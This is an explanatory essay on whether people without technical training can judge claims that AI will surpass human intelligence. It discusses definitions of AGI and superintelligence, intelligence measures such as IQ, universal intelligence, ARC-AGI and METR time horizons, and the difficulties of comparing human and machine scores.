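# Can people without technical training evaluate claims that AI will surpass human intelligence?

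## What does it mean to say AI will surpass human intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Since the 1950s, some AI researchers have predicted that such systems will one day match and then surpass human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) begins its history of the field with a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues, who conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Promises of human-level AI within a few decades soon followed.

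The debate over whether AI will surpass human intelligence used to be mostly among specialists. Now voters, jurors, journalists and officials have to take a view, and most of them cannot read the research. How well they can judge the claim depends partly on what is meant by it, because people use "AI will surpass human intelligence" to mean several quite different things.

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, made a typical claim at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. According to NDTV, he said that, given the rate of progress, there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", or "no later than next year". He also said that by 2030 or 2031 AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively".

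### From single tasks to superintelligence

In its weakest sense, the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence means only that some system will beat people at some task, which nobody disputes. AlphaGo already plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe both systems as superhuman but say neither is a superintelligence, because each works in a single domain.

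A much bigger claim is that one system will match people across most kinds of mental work. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud; Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Many definitions have followed, and they differ in substance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it by ability, requiring the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" across ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it by performance in jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in *Superintelligence and Law*, 2026). A system could take over a great deal of paid work and still be unable to remember what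 happened last week. Hendrycks and colleagues separate the two ideas for a similar reason, noting that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats generality as a matter of degree, with separate levels for systems that can handle several kinds of mental task, most kinds, and all kinds.

The strongest claim is that AI will reach superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. That standard is far above AGI. A system that only matched human experts at nearly everything would fall somewhere between the two.

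Musk's two predictions are at different points on this scale. "Smarter than any human" could mean slightly above AGI or well above it. "Smarter than all of humanity collectively" is at least as demanding as the Google DeepMind definition.

### Which humans, and by when

Most adults cannot read an X-ray or translate Portuguese, so a system can beat the median adult at either task and still be useless in a hospital or a court. A claim that AI has passed "human level" therefore means little unless we know which people it was compared with.

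Researchers have proposed several groups of people to compare AI with. Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework uses skilled adults. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "Competent" system performs most tasks as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, a group that is easier to beat at specialist work. They also distinguish between scoring above the median on all ten mental faculties they list and reaching the 99th percentile on all ten. A system that did the latter could match almost anyone in the sample at anything the tests cover, but they would still want further scrutiny because no sample captures the full range of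 human ability.

Some critics think the whole comparison is misconceived. *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026) argues that "human-level" intelligence has no well-defined reference point, since people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that human cognition is not really general either, so a better measure would be how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The objection about reference points is a good one against the bare phrase "human-level", but it has less force against Burnell and colleagues, who describe a sample that someone could actually recruit. Even with a fixed sample, the human standard rises as people get better textbooks and tools. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence by building one and asking it. Genewein and colleagues rule this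 out by limiting their hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010.

The date in a claim matters as much as which humans AI is being compared with. A claim that AI will surpass humans "eventually" is almost impossible to refute, while one that says "by the end of this year" can soon be proved wrong. Musk has missed such a date before. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported him guessing in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. By Davos, he had pushed the date back a year. This is a reason to discount his timing, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will ever surpass human intelligence.

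A predicted date also needs a probability, but accounts of predictions tend to leave it out. The World Economic Forum (2026) kept Musk's "might" in its account of the session. Euronews (2026) omitted it and reported a prediction that AI would surpass any individual person by the end of 2026, so its readers had a firmer claim to judge than the one Musk made.

### Four parts of the claim

A claim like Musk's contains a question of definition, a report of what AI can do now, a trend, and a causal account of what happens next. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and a speaker can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

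Two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because no experiment settles the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows this by taking the argument that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks, and testing it against five families of definition. The argument can succeed if AGI means doing better on a chosen set of tasks. It fails if AGI means matching the adult's whole range of abilities, or learning unfamiliar puzzles efficiently. If AGI means replacing workers, the evidence is missing, and the Levels of AGI framework put the same systems at its lowest level, "Emerging". Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight today, but the point about definitions doesn't depend on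 them. He also recommends asking who wrote the definition and what they stand to gain from it. For example, according to press coverage that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

As of December 2026, AI's abilities are very uneven. This year AI systems have constructed a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time under an outside force. They have also moved Bun, a programming tool with half a million lines of code, to another language in under two weeks, and have found and confirmed nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted the repairs. Genewein and colleagues, who list these feats, describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. It is hard to say how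 far short they fall, because several human abilities lack good tests. In March, Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, social understanding and metacognition (a system's grasp of its own thinking). Musk's forecast for the end of this year therefore looks about right if "smarter" means better than anyone alive at a good number of hard intellectual tasks, but wrong if it means better at all of them.

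Musk based his forecast on "the rate at which AI is progressing", which is a claim about a trend. Genewein and colleagues put numbers on part of that trend. They estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The combined growth is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". Ten more years at that pace would increase effective compute by a factor of ten billion.

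Intelligence may grow at a different rate from effective compute. If each equal step up in ability takes ten times as much compute as the step before, tenfold annual growth in compute produces steady progress of one step a year. If ability instead rises in proportion to compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think it is impossible to say definitively how the two are related. With other measures of progress, such as the length of task an AI system can finish, it is also unclear exactly what is growing.

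A trend line also doesn't explain why progress should continue, let alone speed up. The usual causal explanation is that AI will take over AI research. Better systems would do better research, which would produce better systems, and so on. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system that could run this whole cycle without human help "recursive AI", and they list it separately from both AGI and superintelligence. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that some experts expect superintelligence as soon as 2027, with AI already speeding up research and a runaway loop a possibility.

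The loop matters because it changes the shape of the growth curve. Under exponential growth, a quantity $x$ grows at a constant percentage rate, so $dx/dt = kx$. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as $x$ rises. In the simplest case, $dx/dt = kx^2$, and $x$ goes to infinity at the finite time $1/(kx_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting value. This is the mathematical idea behind talk of a "singularity". Nothing in nature reaches infinity this way. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth into an S-shaped curve long before that point, but nobody knows where the slowdown would start.

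Someone can consistently accept that AI will reach human level and doubt that it will then go far beyond it. When Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013, they asked about the two separately. They defined human-level AI as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", though one expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human is. They then asked respondents to assume that such a machine existed and estimate how likely it was that machines would go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Those numbers are old, but they show how much of the disagreement can be about whether AI would go far beyond human level once it got there.

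### What it would take to evaluate it

"Evaluate" is nearly as loose a word as "intelligence". At a minimum, it means understanding the claim, which for Musk's sentence means being able to say what would make it true or false. It can also mean checking the evidence, including whether the AI did what its makers announced, whether the test was fair, and whether the growth rates are right. A third meaning is giving the claim a sensible probability, as people do every day about rain without checking the meteorology. A fourth is knowing whom to rely on, which may be possible even for someone who can do none of the other three.

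These skills do not build on one another. A mathematician who can check an AI system's proof line by line might have no idea what to expect by 2031, and a good forecaster who can't follow the proof might give better odds. An official writing a budget probably needs a rough probability and reliable advisers, and can leave the proof to others. So a person may well be able to evaluate the claim in one sense but not in another.

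### Who counts as a layperson

For claims about AI, a layperson is someone without training in AI research, even if they are an expert in something else. Many people fit this definition, and some understand AI better than others. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes three levels of expertise in a field. People with contributory expertise know enough to add to the field, people with interactional expertise know enough to hold a worthwhile conversation with its specialists, and everyone else has no expertise in it.

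Collins drew the middle category from his own experience. He spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and found that he could argue technical points with them although he was not a physicist. In 2000 he had a heated dispute with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, over whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the team enough about noise to justify building the four-kilometre machines. A review in American Scientist describes this ability as being able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk". *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) holds that such understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. It presents the strongest version of the idea, that nobody could tell such a person from a practitioner by conversation alone, as a bold conjecture that may be wrong. The skill comes from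 long immersion in specialists' talk, so a reporter without technical training who has spent ten years around AI laboratories may have it, but someone who has only read three popular books on AI almost certainly does not.

Formal qualifications don't determine who counts as an expert, either. After the Chernobyl disaster dropped radioactive fallout on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, local sheep farmers knew things about sheep, rainwater and grazing that the government's scientists needed but were reluctant to hear. Collins and Evans credit the farmers with contributory expertise. By the same reasoning, they group scientists outside their own specialism with the general public.

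That last move is awkward for the claim about AI, which does not belong to any one specialism. Machine learning covers what current systems can do and why, while psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, covers whether a test measures what its name suggests. What should count as intelligence is partly a philosophical question, whether investment will keep growing is an economic one, and people who study forecasting work on how to put odds on an unprecedented event. The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues has 33 authors, including a psychometrician and an economist. The experts whom Müller and Bostrom polled rated their own expertise slightly lower on the survey's questions about the future (5.85 out of 9) than on technical work in AI (6.26), though the sample included many philosophers.

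An engineer who trains language models contributes to only one of these fields. The engineer is also a layperson on whether a memory test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person, or whether investors will keep multiplying their spending by 2.5 every year. The exception is an engineer who has spent years among people who study these questions.

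## How is intelligence measured in people and in machines?

Calling an AI system "smarter than any human" assumes that people and machines can be measured on the same scale. Psychologists developed a scale for people in the twentieth century. Computer scientists have since proposed scales for machines, but these measure other things, such as how much reward a system collects, how quickly it learns or how long a task it can complete. A system can score well above people on one of these scales and below them on another.

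### The g factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than most to be good at mentally rotating shapes. The pattern has many exceptions, but it holds across sets of tests, populations and cultures, as Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Spearman proposed that a single underlying variable, which he called g for general intelligence, explains it.

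To extract g, a psychologist gives the same tests to a large group of people and works out the correlation between each pair of tests. The correlation is 1 if scores on the two tests rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 if there is no such tendency. The psychologist then looks for the weighted sum of all the tests that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Statisticians call that sum the first principal component, and a person's value on it serves as an estimate of g. (Many psychologists prefer factor analysis, which first sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test, but the idea is much the same.)

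Suppose there are ten tests and every pair correlates at 0.4. If each test contributes one unit of variation, there are ten units, and the first component accounts for 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 of them, or 46%. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for only 10%. In people, the first component usually accounts for 40–60%, according to Krakauer, so g summarises roughly half of the differences between people on a typical set of tests. The other half comes from more specific talents and from chance.

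Researchers generally accept g as a statistical summary, but they dispute whether a single capacity in the mind, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain, causes the correlations between test scores. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that every test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that the overlap between these samples is enough to make the scores correlate. On this view, g is like a consumer price index, which summarises thousands of prices without causing any of them to rise. Such an index can still be useful. As Krakauer reports, g predicts job performance, educational attainment and health, and estimates of g from independently built sets of tests correlate with one another at above 0.95.

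Psychologists also recognise a layer of abilities between g and the individual tests. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed decades of factor studies and arranged their findings in a hierarchy, with g at the top, a handful of broad abilities in the middle and many narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, the stock of things a person has learned. Remembering which words were paired together is a narrow ability. Carroll's hierarchy and earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn were combined into Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Revisions in the late 1990s and 2000s moved almost all the major clinical intelligence tests towards CHC. These tests give a profile of abilities as well as an overall score,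 and two people with the same overall score can have very different profiles.

### IQ is a rank

The overall score usually takes the form of an IQ. To produce one, the test's publisher first gives the test to a large sample of people of each age. A new test-taker's raw score then has a place in the ranking of people of the same age, and the publisher converts that place to a scale on which the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15:

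$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15z$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations the person's score is above or below the average. An IQ of 115 puts someone ahead of about 84% of people, and an IQ of 130 ahead of about 98%.

An IQ score gives a person's position in a population, not an amount of intelligence, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking about a third of the population, while going from 130 to 145 means overtaking about 2%, and nothing in the method shows whether those two steps are equal improvements in thinking. If everybody became better at reasoning overnight, the average IQ would still be 100 once the test's publisher had reset the scale using a new sample.

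The IQ scale also has a practical upper limit. With about eight billion people alive, the top-ranked person would have an IQ of roughly 195, so an "IQ of 1,000" for a future machine would compare it with a population that does not exist. An IQ test could show that a machine outscored everyone in the sample, but not by how much.

### Reward in every possible environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a definition that does without people altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* they took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that idea into a formula:

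$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. A person, a chess program and a thermostat can all count as agents. The symbol $\mu$ stands for an environment, such as a maze or a card game, which responds to each action with something to observe and a reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The large sigma means adding up the results for every environment in $E$, and the total, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's intelligence.

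The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter saw this as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The weights also keep the infinite sum from exceeding 1.

As a simple example of the formula, suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0 scores 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. A generalist that earns 0.6, 0.8 and 1 scores 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.625. The generalist scores slightly higher, despite doing much worse in the environment that has the most weight.

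Nobody can calculate the exact score of a machine or a person. The set of environments, $E$, is infinite, though that alone might not matter much, because the very complex environments have tiny weights. The bigger obstacle is calculating $K$, the complexity of an environment. To be certain that a program is the shortest one that reproduces an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those never stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. So finding a 50-bit program for an environment proves that its complexity is at most 50 bits, but there may be no way to find out whether a shorter program exists.

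The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so changing the language changes the weights. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this can change an agent's score so much that they called the measure entirely subjective. That seems a more serious objection than the impossibility of calculating the measure. Scientists often approximate quantities they cannot compute, but those quantities have to be fixed.

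On this measure, an AI system would surpass humans if its $\Upsilon$ were higher than any person's. It would not have to beat people in every environment, as the generalist in the toy case shows. This and the lack of a ceiling at human level make the measure useful for thinking about superintelligence. But any actual number for "universal intelligence" must come from an approximation, such as the one Legg and Joel Veness built in 2011 by testing programs in a sample of randomly generated environments. To interpret such a number, a layperson would need to know which environments the sample included and whether any people had taken the same test.

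### Learning new skills efficiently

Legg and Hutter's formula scores agents on their success, regardless of how they achieved it. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence that way. He argued, in Krakauer's summary, that benchmark performance measures skill, which developers can increase with enough training data. A program that has studied millions of chess games may play superbly but be unable to learn draughts. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills at tasks that are new to it. If two students reach the same standard in Portuguese, one after a month and the other after five years, the first has shown more intelligence in this sense.

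Chollet devised a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI to test this. In the first two versions, each puzzle includes a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas that people acquire early in life, such as counting and the notion of an object, so specialist knowledge should not help.

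The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what the goal is, and then plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), so it also counts the player's actions. People have solved all of the games, though this doesn't mean any one person can solve them all.

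AI systems have improved quickly on these tests. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24.03%, and the 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the foundation's account of the results, released on 4 December. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, the first perfect score by any model.

The same model scored 70.3% on the same test with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A provider adapter instead preserves the model's own reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. The choice of harness also affects the ranking, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, with 81.2%.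 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. After OpenAI changed two settings so that its GPT-5.6 Sol could retain its reasoning and condense its history, the model finished all six levels.

On Chollet's definition, AI would surpass humans if it could learn any new skill from less experience than a person needs. The closest evidence so far is from September, when GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. That figure is a share of levels, not a percentile among players, so it doesn't show how the model would compare with the best players. The action count also starts when the game does, so it excludes both the model's training and what the person learned growing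 up.

To interpret an ARC-AGI score, a reader needs to know which version of the test it refers to, which harness the model used and how much the run cost. ARC Prize regards a solution as less intelligent if it takes more resources, so the foundation counts actions and plots cost against performance on its *Leaderboard*. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard harness cost about $26,000. A perfect score does not show that AGI has arrived. The foundation says its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and it designs a new test when models close the gap on an existing one. ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, is due in early 2027.

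### The AGI score

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities of CHC theory into ten domains, whereas Chollet had looked for one ability that underlies all the others. They collected tasks for each domain from the kinds of tests psychologists give to people, and added up the results. Each domain is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means the system matches a well-educated adult. The tasks range from recalling the gist of a story to naming the geometry of a molecule. Some are very easy for people, such as judging whether it takes longer to make a sandwich or bake bread.

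They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each domain has a maximum of 10%.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
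| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
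| Total | | 27% | 57% |

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 57% score is out of date as of December 2026, but the pattern of scores across abilities is still instructive. In two years, the models went from zero to 7% in reasoning and from 4% to full marks in mathematics, but made no progress in storing new memories. GPT-5 knew far more than any educated adult about many subjects, yet it could not learn from one day to the next, as adults do without trying.

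GPT-5's 57% is a count of marks, and the framework gives no reason to think that every mark stands for the same amount of intelligence, so the score does not mean that GPT-5 was 57% as intelligent as a person. It also does not mean that developers had done 57% of the work, since the remaining marks could be easier or much harder to earn than the earlier ones. A layperson should look at the ten separate scores before the total, because a system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would reach 90% and still be unable to do most jobs.

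The weights need some care as well. When a psychologist extracts g, the weights come out of the correlations between people's scores. Here the researchers chose equal weights themselves, in order to reward breadth, and a different choice would have given a different total. (Language models have a statistical general factor of their own, but it plays no part in the AGI score, and researchers disagree about whether to average such different abilities at all.)

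The framework's scale stops at 100%, the score for matching an adult, so it suits a claim that AI has reached human level but can't be used to judge a claim about superintelligence. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in 2026, which Faisal mentions, could not have added any points. The framework also leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge.

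Hendrycks and colleagues designed their measure as a collection of tasks that anyone can set by hand, without special software, so laypeople can do more with it than with most measures. Someone who doubts that a model can remember a story could tell the model one and ask about it the following week.

### The length of task an AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their ability in a familiar unit, time. A system's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

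METR begins with a set of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original set as software and research work that took people from one second to 16 hours. METR times people with the relevant skills as they attempt the tasks. A task's length is the average time of those who succeed, and if nobody succeeds, METR estimates how long it would take. The AI system then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

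The results form a scatter of successes and failures, with more failures among the longer tasks. METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve, through the scatter. It relates the chance of success $p$ to the logarithm of the human time $t$, which comes to the same thing as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The number $\beta$ controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the fraction $t/h$ is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever the value of $\beta$. The fitting procedure finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the observed successes and failures.

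*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures, published on 20 November. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. When METR first published its trend in March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling every seven months since 2019, or growing a little over threefold a year.

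The 27 hours refer to how long the work would take a human. The AI may need only a fraction of that time, and the figure does not measure how long it can keep running. The figure also assumes a 50% chance of success, which few employers would accept from their staff. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore gives an 80% horizon as well, and the formula shows why this is always shorter. If $\beta$ were 1, to take an illustrative value, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% chance of completing tasks that take 6.75 hours, but only about a 40% chance with tasks that take a 40-hour week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that leading models can complete tasks of about a working week. That headline omits the chance of success, and 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

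The exact number of hours is also much less certain than the trend. In March, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old task set had few very long tasks, that the human times for many of those were guesses, and that the best models were close to completing every task in it. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two people to do each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

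ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on the measured times people took to complete the tasks. METR's method ignores people who tried a task and failed, so a task that most people fail can be counted as short if one person solves it quickly. Allowing for the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes all the horizons by the same factor does not affect their growth rate. An error that grows with the length of the task would affect it, for instance if METR's most skilled people worked on the hardest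 tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon is not necessarily a tenfold increase in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) thinks the problem affects every measure of AI ability, because none has a unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. The measures can show which of two systems is better but not by how much, so they can't on their own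 support claims that the latest model was a "big leap".

It is hard to say what surpassing humans would look like on this scale, because it measures tasks by how long they take people and no point on it represents human level. An AI with a horizon of 2,000 hours would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a working year. But people also complete projects that take a decade, and fail at some that should take an afternoon. Giving people and AI systems the same tasks and comparing their results is more informative. Kinniment and colleagues did this and found that the models usually matched or beat the skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks.

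Those tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update also included work that calls for judgement, and that the models did worse on it. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

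## Why are human and machine scores hard to compare?

METR gave people and AI systems the same tasks, which avoids some of the problems of using separate scales. But the same task may test one ability in a person and a different one in a machine. There may also be no single quantity on which both can be ranked. Any overall score depends on how someone combined its parts, and "human performance" depends on which humans took the test and what resources they had. Each of these objections has a reply, some much better than others.

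### The leaked exam

Suppose two students both score 91 on a chemistry exam with 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Anna has studied chemistry for a year. Ben knows no chemistry, but he saw the exam beforehand, memorised 88 answers and guessed the other 12, getting three right. On a new version of the exam, Anna will score about 91 again and Ben about 25.

The exam measured Anna's ability in chemistry but Ben's memory. Psychologists would say it had construct validity for Anna, because it measured the ability it was meant to measure, but not for Ben. So construct validity depends on who takes a test as well as what is in it.

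To compare two groups, a test also needs measurement invariance. This means that anyone with a given level of ability has the same chance of getting a given score, whichever group they belong to. If $X$ is the score, $\theta$ the ability and $G$ the group, the condition is

$$P(X \mid \theta, G) = P(X \mid \theta)$$

Scores on the leaked exam aren't comparable between people who had seen it beforehand and people who hadn't. For someone who knows no chemistry, a score of 91 is quite likely after seeing the exam but almost impossible otherwise.

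Psychologists check for invariance by matching people from two groups on overall ability and looking for questions that one group finds much harder. For example, a sum about cricket scores might be harder for Americans than for Indians who are equally good at arithmetic, so the test's publisher would drop the question. The same check on people and language models would probably flag so many questions that little of the test would remain. In 2025, GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics but could not store a new memory, a combination that hardly any human test-taker has.

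Language models may have already seen the questions on an exam, because developers train them on much of the internet, including old exam papers with the answers. The obvious remedy is to use new questions. The research group Epoch AI did something similar with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly ten years old and well covered in the models' training data. The researchers also had the models play the sequel, which came out this year (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that depended on memorised advice should have done badly at the sequel.

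Unsolved problems are even better tests, since nobody can memorise an answer that does not exist yet. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that in November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI system's proof of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. Memorisation may still inflate scores on particular benchmarks, but it can't account for results like this.

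A subtler form of the objection accepts that the machine solves the problem but denies that it uses the ability a person would use. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer human-like thinking from human-level answers. Their example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts human choices well, and its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues looked at one of the experiments, in which people make two choices in a row and psychologists infer how far they plan ahead. Other language models, which had read a description of the task but weren't specially trained on it, matched human choices about as well as Centaur did. If systems that differ in this way produce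 much the same answers, the answers alone can't show that any of them works like a human mind.

For many claims about capability, the mechanism doesn't matter. Da Pelo and colleagues themselves point out that aeroplanes fly by a different mechanism from birds. If "smarter than any human" means proving theorems that no human could prove, we can count the theorems and ignore how the machine proved them.

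How a system produces its answers matters more when someone uses a test result to predict what the system will do elsewhere. An employer who hires a person with a law degree can assume that she will also remember her clients' names and learn from her mistakes, because people who can earn the degree can nearly always do those things too. A machine that passes the same exams may not have those abilities. Its score on an exam written for humans is therefore good evidence of how it will do on similar exams, but much weaker evidence of how well it would do the job that the exam qualifies people for.

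### One factor among the models

The g factor is why it makes some sense to call one person more intelligent than another. Krakauer looked for a similar factor among AI models. He collected the scores of 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. He treated the models like people taking a set of tests and extracted the first principal component, as a psychologist would to estimate g. Four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics and programming, had enough scores to compare periods.

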